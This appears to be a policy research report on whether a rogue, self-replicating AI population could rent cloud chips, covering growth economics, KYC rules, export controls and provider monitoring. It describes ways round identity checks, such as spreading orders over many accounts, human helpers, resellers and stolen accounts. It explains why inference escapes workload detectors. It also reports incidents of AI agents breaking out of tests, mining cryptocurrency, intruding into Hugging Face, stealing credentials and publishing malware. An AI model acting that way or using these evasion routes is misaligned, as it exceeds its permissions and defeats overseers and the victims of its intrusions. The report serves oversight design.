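When many chips train a model together, each works through a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The chips must combine their results before any can start the next step. For a 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per value, each exchange involves about 54 gigabytes. According to AWS's published specifications, chips inside one of Amazon's B200 servers can exchange data at 1,800 gigabytes per second, and each server has network links totaling 400 gigabytes per second. Over those network links, 54 gigabytes takes about 0.14 seconds. Over a 1-gigabit internet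 connection, it takes more than seven minutes, so a run of 100,000 steps would include about 500 days of waiting.

Training methods that combine results less often greatly reduce the delay. If each site did 500 steps independently between exchanges, the same run would spend only about a day waiting. But every site would still need to hold the whole model and the data structures used to train it, which typically take around 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 gigabytes here. The sites would therefore have to be eight-chip servers, not scattered single chips, let alone home computers. For K3, the same rule gives about 45 terabytes, the memory of roughly 156 B300s, though methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less.

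Cost is the larger obstacle to training from scratch. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens (a round number for illustration), would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second, one H100 would take 4.3 million hours and cost nearly $13 million. Four thousand linked H100s would finish in about 45 days. A population with that much money could get a comparable model much sooner by downloading one, so it would most likely use training to fine-tune an existing model on one or two servers.

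### When growth pays for itself

For steady growth, each rented machine must pay for its own successor before someone shuts it down. Let *N* be the number of copies, counting one rented chip and the agents on it as one copy. Let *s* be each copy's daily surplus after rent and other running costs, *S* the cost of setting up another copy, and *h* the fraction of copies that shut down each day. If the population spends its whole surplus on new copies, then

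d*N*/d*t* = (*s*/*S* − *h*)*N*.

Each copy pays for *s*/*S* new ones per day, so the payback time is *S*/*s* days. A copy lasts 1/*h* days on average. The population grows if this average life is longer than the payback time. R, the average number of successors per copy, is the average life divided by the payback time.

With a surplus of $14 a day and a set-up cost of $140, payback takes 10 days. If copies last 20 days on average, then *h* is 0.05 and the population grows at 5% a day. It doubles in about 14 days and reaches a thousand times its original size in about 138. If copies last only 10 days on average, the two terms cancel and the population doesn't grow. If they last 5 days, it halves every week. Defenders can therefore stop the growth by bringing the average life below the payback time, even if they don't catch every copy quickly. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for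 companies to detect an intrusion, though that figure is for hacked machines, not paying customers.

The example's numbers are invented, but rents give a sense of what they require. With an H100 at $71 a day, a surplus of $14 means each chip must earn about $85 a day, week after week. So far, no agent experiment has documented a reliable income like that. The $140 would cover about two days' rent, which leaves a new copy very little time to find work. A 20% rise in rents would eliminate the surplus. The H100's price rose by more than that in 2026, and the H200's rose by 14.7% in a single week in November.

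Failed installations raise the set-up cost. The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finished copying its weights in 27 Palisade runs and got a replica working in 16 of them, or 59%. If each failure wasted the full $140, a working copy would cost about $236 and take 17 days to pay for. If copies lasted 20 days on average, the population would still grow, but it would double only every 75 days. The time spent copying files hardly matters, because Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy, compared with a payback time of 10 days.

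The equation also assumes that copies pool their money. If each copy saved for its own successor and lost its savings when it was shut down, the population would grow much more slowly or shrink. With a 20-day average life, 39% of copies would disappear before the tenth day, when they could first afford a successor. Each survivor would then add one copy, so the population would grow by about 21% every 10 days and double in 36 days instead of 14. With a 10-day average life, it would shrink by about a quarter every 10 days. A shared wallet avoids this loss, but a single theft or freeze could then take all the copies' savings.

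### What a windfall buys

Theft can bring in more money at once than steady work would in years. If a pair of H100s rents for $8 an hour, $100,000 would rent one pair for 12,500 hours, or about 17 months. It could also rent 1,000 pairs for 12.5 hours, if a provider had them. The same amount would rent an eight-B300 server to run K3.1 Pro for about 48 days at the market price.

A single pair of chips suits slow work and attracts little attention, but it has to go unnoticed for more than a year to use all the money. A burst on 1,000 pairs suits jobs that split into many independent parts, and it would end before most investigations started. However, an order for 2,000 chips from a new customer attracts much more attention than an order for two.

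Neither option makes the population self-supporting. In the growth model, $100,000 would set up 714 copies at $140 each. If each copy earned $14 a day and lasted 20 days on average, the windfall would save the roughly 131 days needed to grow to that number from a single copy. If copies lasted 5 days on average, only about five would be left after seven weeks. The money raises *N* once but doesn't change *s*, *S* or *h*, unless the copies use their time on better hardware to find a more profitable business or a way to stay running longer.

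### Where the growth stops

The equation treats the daily surplus and the set-up cost as constants, which is reasonable for ten copies but wrong for ten thousand. The first limit is likely to be income. Suppose the copies' kind of work brings in $85,000 a day in total, enough for 1,000 copies to earn $85 each, and any additional copies have to share that income. At about 1,090 copies, each earns $78 and has a surplus of $7, which pays for just enough new copies to replace the 5% that shut down each day. Growth stops there, only 9% above the 1,000 copies that could each earn $85. To keep growing, the copies would have to find new kinds of work or new victims.

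Supply is the next limit. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find chips, reported that in early 2026 providers had no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU. Some of the largest specialist providers had stopped selling single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. Prices have risen steeply since then, which suggests that the shortage continues. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* notes that large technology companies secure supplies through long-term agreements, while smaller buyers have less bargaining power.

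A rogue population would be the weakest kind of buyer. Most rentals are under negotiated contracts, and SemiAnalysis found that large providers prefer terms of at least a year, and ideally two or three. At the March one-year contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s would cost $20.6 million for the year. AI companies seeking contracts longer than four years were agreeing to pay over 20% in advance. A tenant that expects to last 20 days can't make good use of such a contract, and it would lose the deposit if the provider discovered its identity.

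Short rentals avoid the long commitment, but providers limit their size. Cloud companies set quotas on how much an account may rent, and a new customer usually has to ask for more. AWS reservations last from one day to several weeks, and customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead (ITPro, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*). According to AWS, blocks of 64 servers aren't available for every type of machine in every region. A block of that size with H100s has 512 chips and costs about $73,000 a day, payable in advance. The population could run more copies by spreading its orders over many accounts and providers, but it would have to get each account approved and still wouldn't have the linked chips that a large training run needs.

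The largest row in the table, 4,000 B300s, is still small by AI industry standards. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies signing four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, enough to power about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that ratio, 4,000 B300s would draw about 8 megawatts. The largest AI data centers draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly 480,000 such chips, so 4,000 would be less than 1% of one data center's capacity.

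With a 20-day average life, a population would grow from 4,000 chips to 480,000 in 96 days under the growth equation. Rent would then be about $125 million a day, for chips that AI companies have mostly reserved years in advance. Even a successful rogue population would more likely end up with a few servers, or a few hundred, from providers that still rent by the hour. That would be more than enough to run the best open-weight model around the clock, but far too little to compete with an AI company at training models.

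## Know-your-customer checks on cloud accounts

Anyone who rents a chip needs an account with the provider, which can check the customer's identity before opening one. Banks have had to make such checks for decades. Researchers and the US government have proposed similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing power, mainly to keep advanced chips away from foreign militaries and to learn who is training the largest models. A rogue AI looking for its first server would need far less computing power than those customers, so it would fall below the main proposed thresholds for checks.

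### How the checks work in banking

In US banking, know-your-customer (KYC) duties last as long as the customer has an account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes these duties as a model for cloud companies. A bank must identify each customer, assess the customer's risk, and examine riskier customers more closely. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must then keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government.

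Banks identify a company's beneficial owners because a criminal can hide behind a company whose papers are in order. US rules define a beneficial owner as any individual who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. An AI could, in principle, run a company through a director who did whatever it asked. The director would be the only person to name on the form, so the bank would verify a real person without learning that an AI made the decisions.

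Monitoring the account partly addresses this. A small design studio that receives payments from hundreds of strangers and spends nearly all the money on servers looks odd, whoever its director is. The bank can ask what the studio is doing without suspecting that an AI is involved.

According to Egan and Heim, regulators failed to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Structuring is now a crime in itself, but any check that starts at a published threshold has the same problem.

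Shell companies have been another persistent weakness. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) planned to make companies registered in the United States name the people who control them, starting in January 2024. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. A compute seller that copied the banks' rules would therefore have to find out for itself who controlled an American company.

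### What sellers of computing power ask for

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US law did not require cloud providers to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. Providers check customers largely to make sure the customers will pay.

A new customer at a large cloud provider typically gives contact details and a payment card. The provider can then rely partly on the bank's know-your-customer checks, because the bank has already identified the cardholder. If the card is stolen, the provider may have to return the money and loses the chip time, so it has good reason to look for fraud. Egan and Heim expect that providers already try to spot one customer posing as several, since people do this to get around ordinary terms of service.

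Larger orders get more attention. New accounts usually have quotas, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team as well. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider may already do something like KYC for such orders, because it wants to know whether the customer can pay. Since this checks credit more than security, a customer with enough money and no history might pass.

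Some companies that specialize in renting out AI chips sell single servers by the hour through a website, much as the large clouds do, while others mainly sign long contracts with companies they know. A short-lived rogue tenant would need a seller that rents by the hour.

Marketplaces for private machines connect people who own graphics cards with people who want to rent them. The owner normally deals only with the marketplace, so any identity check depends on the marketplace. An owner could host a rogue copy for weeks without knowing it.

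Some networks that rent out machines take payment in cryptocurrency and may treat a wallet as the account. Unlike with a card payment, no bank has identified the payer. The payment is also generally final, so the seller doesn't lose money if the customer turns out to be someone else. The seller can still ask for identification, but it has less commercial reason to.

Cryptocurrency is the easiest form of payment for an agent to use without help, and projects such as Automaton rely on it. But an agent needs funds in its wallet before it can buy anything. If a person supplied the first funds, that person did the part of the job that agents have found hardest, and the purchase itself mostly requires calling a service in the right format. Private machines suit small models better than large ones, because few private owners have anything like the eight-B300 server that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs.

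### Checks designed for frontier training

Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud providers run bank-style checks on customers whose use approached the amount of computing needed to train a frontier model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time.

The provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing operations, calculated by multiplying the chip-hours it already records for billing by the chip's speed. Warnings would go off at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

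The checks would be thorough. A company would provide proof of incorporation, lists of directors and senior managers, and the home address and government ID number of each beneficial owner. It would also describe what it wanted the chips for and, where relevant, who it was renting them to. The provider would check this information against government registries, then watch for signs that the actual use didn't match the stated purpose. One of the suggested warning signs, an unclear source of funding, would fit a rogue AI very well.

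A small tenant would never reach this stage, though. Some proposals set the limit at 10²⁵ operations for a training run. At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second for each H100, an eight-chip server would take about 99 years to reach it. A thousand H100s running continuously under one account would take more than nine months, and renting them for that long would cost about $20 million.

This isn't a flaw in a scheme for overseeing training, and Egan and Heim explicitly exclude inference, which is what a rogue population would mostly do. They consider an AI customer only in a footnote, where they imagine one behaving like a computer worm and seeking more compute to copy itself. They suggest that providers verify that customers are legitimate legal entities. To be of any use, that check would have to apply well below the level of GPT-4.

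Egan and Heim suggest that light checks could apply to all rented infrastructure, with full investigation reserved for the largest customers. The light checks are the important part for the rogue AI scenario, though most of their paper is about the full investigation.

The mismatch is larger in proposals to halt dangerous training altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes KYC among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set limit. One figure it cites from regulatory proposals is a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at top speed. That is about ten times the 10,000 chips that a very successful rogue population would have.

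### The US proposal on foreign customers

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify and record the identities of people applying for accounts. The order was meant to fight malicious hacking, so it wasn't limited to large AI customers. Egan and Heim note that the government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy again promised to carry out the order.

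In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to have a program for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. This requirement came from a separate order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023.

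The department had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting but left the 2021 order on identities in place. But a proposed rule isn't binding, so providers' identity checks remained largely a matter of company policy.

The 2024 proposal would have fit this scenario better than the training thresholds do, because its identity check would not have been limited to customers using hundreds of chips. Its weakness was that the full check applied only to foreigners. A rogue AI could have used a false American identity, and it would then have had to get past only whatever the provider did to decide who was foreign.

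### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that did take effect has a different purpose. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centers elsewhere, which they could often do even though US law restricted sales of those chips to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

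Under the rule, a seller of the chips needs a license if it knows they will go to a data center that gives companies from listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

To show that it doesn't have such knowledge, the seller has to collect information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls the center's customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), if the data center refuses or can't answer, that is a warning sign, and the law presumes that the seller knew unless the seller resolves it.

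The limit is 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and it takes roughly 758 H100s to reach the limit. National Law Review (2026) gets the same count from a slightly higher figure of 15,832 per chip, and calculates that 223 of the newer B300s would also exceed the limit.

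| Limit | Size in H100s | Market rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of eight chips, for comparison | 8 | $570 |
| November 2026 rule (12 million TPP) | 758 | $54,000 |
| Yearly allowance per customer in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced (26.9 million TPP) | 1,700 | $120,000 |
| Cluster limit cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues (10²⁰ operations per second) | 101,000 | $7.2 million |

A population renting its first server would be far below the limit. Even 27 servers with eight B300s each total only 11.7 million TPP. By the rough count in the previous section, 27 such servers could run about 4,900 agents on the best open-weight model available, and renting the servers would cost $56,000 a day.

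The rule would miss a rogue tenant mainly because its limit applies only to customers tied to listed countries. A tenant with a convincing identity from somewhere else could rent any amount, however large, without triggering it. The rule also doesn't cover chips in American data centers. National Law Review points out that nobody has exported those chips, so computing power rented from a US facility falls outside the text. This makes some sense for an export control, because US authorities can reach domestic facilities by other means, but it means the country with the most AI chips got no new identity check for the people who rent them there.

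Still, the rule could help indirectly. Foreign data centers that want American chips have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, because they can't otherwise tell whether a Chinese company does. They might find it simpler to check every customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the control covers access through intermediaries, and that chips already installed abroad can come under it if their use changes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) expects that suppliers and operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, though existing contracts may not let them ask.

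Small data centers have less reason to check their customers. A seller with only 500 H100s has 7.9 million TPP and couldn't exceed the new limit even if every customer were Chinese. An older control, as the agency now reads it, can still apply when a company from a listed country is a data center's main user, but it would rarely affect a seller with many small customers. A rogue AI would be most likely to approach small sellers like these.

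A related rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January makes it a condition of certain chip exports to China that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The list of unauthorized parties comes from export law, so it wouldn't include a rogue AI using a clean name.

It is also unclear whether the November rule will hold up in court. The agency had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The agency now says a 2023 rule already restricted the practice, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If a court decided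 that export law covers chips but not renting them out, a future rule against rogue tenants would need a different legal basis.

### What a much lower threshold would do

Suppose every provider limited unverified customers to eight chips. A population that wanted 10,000 chips without completing an identity check would need 1,250 accounts. Each account would need its own contact details and means of payment to look like a separate customer, and each would give providers another chance to notice something wrong.

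The growth model in the previous section gives a sense of how much this matters. There, a chip earned a surplus of $14 a day, setting up another cost $140, and each lasted 20 days on average. Let *a* be the cost of creating one account that passes as a new customer, and *c* the number of chips it can rent. The set-up cost per chip rises from *S* to *S* + *a*/*c*, and the population stops growing when

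*a* = *c* × (*s* × *L* − *S*),

where *s* is the daily surplus and *L* the average life in days. With a cap of eight chips, this gives 8 × (280 − 140) = $1,120. If each new account cost more than that, the population would shrink. At $500 an account it would still grow, but the doubling time would rise from 14 days to 36.

With a cap of one chip per account, an account cost of $140 would be enough to stop the growth, but with a cap of 758 chips the cost would have to exceed $106,000. A high cap therefore makes a false account almost free compared with the chips it can be used to rent. These figures depend on invented earnings, but the break-even cost is proportional to the cap whatever the earnings are.

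The risk of exposure also grows with the number of accounts. If each account had a 1% chance of leading investigators to all the others, the chance that none did would be 89% for a population with 12 accounts (96 chips) and less than one in 200,000 for a population with 1,250. Real accounts wouldn't be equally risky or fully independent, but the copies' shared habits should make the links between accounts easier to find.

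The cap wouldn't stop the population from getting its first server. One unverified account is enough to rent eight chips, and eight B300s could run Kimi K3.1 Pro. A cap counted in chips would also allow more computing power with every new generation of hardware. A cap on total processing performance (TPP) would avoid this. If it were set at the level of eight H100s, about 127,000 TPP, it would allow two B300s but not three. Two B300s have 576 gigabytes of memory in total, far too little for K3.1 Pro.

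A limit on total use could also catch tenants that start small and stay. If a provider required identification after 1,000 H100-hours, a customer renting eight chips would reach the limit in just over five days, before the chips in the example had earned enough to pay for more. A customer renting one chip would take about 42 days. Using both limits would still allow short experiments without identification and make it harder to run continuously without it, although a customer could reset the total by opening a new account.

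Both limits work much better if providers share information about their customers. Otherwise a population could rent eight chips from each of a hundred sellers, and no seller would see a customer with more than eight. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. They warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, but note that the authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyber threats.

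### False names, helpers and sellers abroad

The models that AISI tested in 2025 all failed a simple simulated identity check, but better models have come out since then. An AI that can produce images would presumably find it easier to pass a check that asks only for a photograph of a document than one that compares the details with a government registry. Even a perfect document check establishes only that a person exists, not that this person opened the account or is the one using it a month later.

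Human helpers are a bigger problem, because someone who supports the AI, or who takes a fee and doesn't ask questions, can pass an identity check with a genuine passport. Egan and Heim also propose asking customers why they are renting, but they admit that a provider can rarely verify the answer.

Relying on human helpers is still risky for the AI, because a helper can talk to the police, demand more money or keep the chips, and the AI can't take a dishonest one to court. The provider can also give investigators the helper's name, which it couldn't do with an anonymous wallet. A helper who passed the full check could rent far more than eight chips, since the cap applies only to unverified accounts. But the population would then depend on one person and one account, which is close to the single point of failure that dispersal was supposed to avoid.

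Resellers also weaken the check. A large cloud may have verified a company that rents a thousand chips from it and resells them in small pieces to customers the cloud has never heard of. The November 2026 rule addresses this by applying to more than the direct customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule even covers customers who train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. A rule for small tenants could also extend beyond the direct customer by making resellers apply the same limits and holding them responsible when they don't, since a large cloud could hardly investigate every subtenant.

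Sellers in countries with no such rules would still be available. US companies owned most of the large data centers in 2023, so an American requirement would cover a large part of the market. But Egan and Heim expected unilateral action to push customers who value privacy toward less regulated providers. They thought the United States could ultimately enforce KYC abroad by threatening to withhold chips. The November rule is a version of that threat, since a foreign data center that won't describe its customers may not get its next shipment of chips. I doubt the government would use the same pressure over customers with eight chips, because it would have to request records on a vast number of small tenants to find the few, if any, that a rogue AI controlled.

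A few sellers that skipped the checks could be enough to supply the rogue population with a modest number of chips. But these sellers would have limited stock, and during a shortage they can choose among paying customers and raise prices. A population that could rent only from them would struggle to reach thousands of chips, and investigators would know which sellers to check.

### Privacy and cost

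Many people who rent a few chips have good reasons not to hand over a passport. A journalist might be analyzing leaked files, and a researcher might live under a government that watches what its citizens study. Storing identity documents also makes a company a target for thieves, who could use the stolen identities to pass other sellers' checks.

Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection with a scheme that doesn't require access to customers' code or data. It uses chip-hours and the types of machines ordered, which the provider needs for billing anyway. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to prevent them from seeing customers' work. KYC is compatible with this because it concerns the customer rather than what the chips are doing.

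That reply covers the contents of the machine but not the customer's name. An eight-chip cap is a better answer for individuals, because it would leave the smallest customers unverified and most private projects don't need an eight-chip server for weeks. But a rogue AI could use the same allowance, as already described.

Cost is the other common objection. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect few customers, mostly those of companies large enough to absorb the expense. They expect customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, so hardly anyone would be checked by accident.

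This doesn't apply at a threshold of eight chips, where universities, startups and small businesses would all need checks. But a basic check costs little compared with what these customers spend. If it cost $10 per customer, that would equal about 25 minutes' rent for eight H100s at November prices. Tracing the owners of a company with several layers of subsidiaries costs much more, so it would make sense to do that only when orders are larger or funding is unclear.

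The checks would burden small sellers most, because they have no compliance department and might lose customers to a competitor that asked fewer questions. They could pay companies that already verify identities for banks to run the checks, but the record of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that a rule without penalties wouldn't get them to do it properly.

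## How providers could notice and shut down a rogue tenant

A provider checks a customer's identity once, but a rented server produces records for as long as it runs. The provider could use those records to find a rogue tenant that had passed the check or had rented too little to face one. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examine what such records can show and propose that cloud companies help governments oversee AI roughly as banks help them fight money laundering. But they focus on the few customers able to train or deploy frontier models and deliberately leave smaller customers alone, so their methods aren't aimed at a rogue tenant with eight chips.

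### What the records contain

According to Heim and colleagues, providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses and payment details, along with the times, devices and internet addresses of their logins. They also meter the chip-hours they bill for and the data going in and out. Interviews with six providers suggested that many also collect technical data, such as network traffic between machines and how busy each chip is, to improve their services. They normally can't inspect a customer's code, model weights or the text a model writes.

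Providers measure chip-hours themselves, so a customer can hardly falsify them the way it could a name. But these records do little to distinguish a rogue tenant from an ordinary one. A rogue tenant that runs eight chips around the clock uses 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and so does a company that runs a busy customer-service chatbot on eight chips. Installing Kimi K3.1 Pro requires downloading more than 1.5 terabytes, but every customer who runs the model has to do that. Login records might be more revealing. If dispersed copies of the AI managed the account, they could connect from unrelated homes and offices, though a small company with remote staff might look similar.

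Victims can give a provider information that its meters don't record. If a server sends fraudulent emails or attacks other machines, its internet address may appear in the victims' logs. They can look up which provider owns the address and complain. Lawful work produces no such complaints, so a complaint gives the provider a reason to examine that tenant. If the fraud or attack runs through a hijacked home computer, the complaint leads to that computer first, and someone still has to trace the connection to the rented server.

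### Measuring how much a tenant computes

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" to mean estimating how many operations a customer has run. The simplest method, from Egan and Heim, is to keep a running total of chip-hours multiplied by chip speed. A more exact method uses hardware measurements, such as how many instructions a chip has executed or how much data has passed through its memory.

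The simple method gives a ceiling, because chips rarely run at top speed. In one example of frontier training, Heim and colleagues assume that the chips achieve 34% of their top speed, so the ceiling would be about three times the true figure. The ceiling is much less informative for inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. At its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, an H100 could generate about 124,000 tokens per second with a model of 4 billion active parameters. Zhou and Freeman's conversion implies about 1,300, so the ceiling could be about 95 times the true figure. Much of the difference probably comes from time the chip spends fetching weights from memory.

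A provider can thus use compute accounting to work out how much machine time a tenant had and roughly how many copies it could have run at most. That is enough to enforce a cap on unverified customers, such as the 1,000 H100-hours discussed in the previous section, but not to find out what the copies were doing.

### Training stands out, but inference doesn't

Providers could use the same technical data to sort jobs by type, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. They suggest listing the hardware setups that could efficiently train a frontier model and ignoring the vast majority of other jobs. A customer that rents tens of thousands of linked chips is probably training something large. This filter would exclude a tenant with eight chips before anyone looked at its activity.

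For the remaining jobs, a provider could train a classifier on power use, chip activity and communication between machines. Earlier researchers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures, but they mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a provider would face. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

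Classifiers have since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use, every second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model, and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200. From five seconds of data, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models new to the classifier.

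Training is recognizable because it repeatedly updates the model's weights. It takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that the updates leave a distinctive pattern in the power draw. A tenant that only runs a model never makes these updates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses inference as its innocent case, comparing a data center that trains a model with an otherwise identical one that runs inference in place of the main training run. A rogue population running an open-weight model would be part of that innocent background. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most hardware monitoring proposals target training and that the field has no comprehensive framework for governing inference.

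A finer classifier might recognize what kind of model a tenant is running. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that distinguishes families of inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy. But its measurements add at least 1,200% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 hours or more. Even a fast version wouldn't help much, because many lawful customers run the same open-weight models. The rogue tenant differs in its instructions, its stored notes and what it does with the answers, and the provider doesn't read that data. A population that fine-tuned its model might trigger a training detector, but so might any startup adapting a model to its own business.

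Confidential computing hides even more, because chips such as the H100 can keep a customer's code and data in a protected area that the provider can't read. The provider can still measure hours and network traffic and switch the machine off. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might one day use this hardware to prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. Such proofs would be more useful for checking which data went into a training run than for catching a rogue tenant, which could truthfully prove that it was running an unmodified open-weight model.

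### How long recent incidents went unnoticed

In several recent incidents, AI agents got into systems they had no permission to use. None of these agents was a self-funded replicator, but the incidents give some idea of who notices such activity and how quickly.

Alibaba's ROME agent used chips meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm after detecting a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of mining. The researchers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes software that could already report how many resources each test environment was using, but heavy chip use is normal during training, while mining traffic is not. A rogue tenant that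 sold translations would produce no comparable signal.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and counts 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it noticed within about a week. Hugging Face was using a language model to sort its security alerts, and SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between the alerts revealed the break-in.

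Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it learned who was responsible. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model the attackers were using, or whether it was a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, but if the agents had been running on downloaded weights, there might have been no company to do so.

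OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. Neither of the first two organizations it reached had noticed anything.

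In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. The company had full transcripts of what the models wrote and did, far more than a cloud provider would have. It still took months to notice, mainly because nobody had been looking for such incidents. A cloud provider could also keep good records for months without learning anything from them, unless a complaint or an automatic alarm prompted someone to look.

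The response was much faster in one of the Anthropic incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 machines had run it, and the model then used credentials stolen from a security company to get into the company's database. The same run was also a small real-world test of whether the model could get money and accounts. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to sign up for the email address. It tried several ways to get money for the phone number, all of which failed, but it eventually found a free alternative.

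In another case, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it at least a month later, in August.

### Detection time and payback time

In the earlier growth example, a copy needs 10 days to pay for its successor. If the population reinvested all its surplus and lost no copies, it would grow by a factor of e^(*t*/10) in *t* days. The table gives this growth factor for the delays in the recent incidents.

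| Time until someone noticed | Incident | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 hour | Malicious program on PyPI | Almost none |
| 1 week at most | Hugging Face intrusion | 2 times |
| 1 month at least | Medicare portal, until OpenAI learned of it | 20 times |
| 12 weeks at least | Earliest of the three breaches Anthropic found in July | 4,400 times |

The last figure is unrealistic, because limits on income and chip supply would slow growth long before then. The 10-day payback time is also based on invented earnings. With a payback time of 60 days, a 12-week delay would allow only about fourfold growth. Still, the comparison suggests that a monthly review of customers would come too late if a population ever became reliably profitable.

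A quiet tenant might go unnoticed for longer than the agents in the table did. Those agents all got into systems they weren't authorized to use, which gave someone a chance to notice. A tenant that pays for its server and does lawful work on it wouldn't break into anything. But for now, such a tenant would struggle to cover its rent, so it might run out of money before anyone found it.

### When the account is stolen

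An AI that takes over somebody else's cloud account doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the owner already has. It may also inherit a good payment history and a higher limit on how many chips it can rent. The AI would need the account's credentials, and agents stole cloud credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

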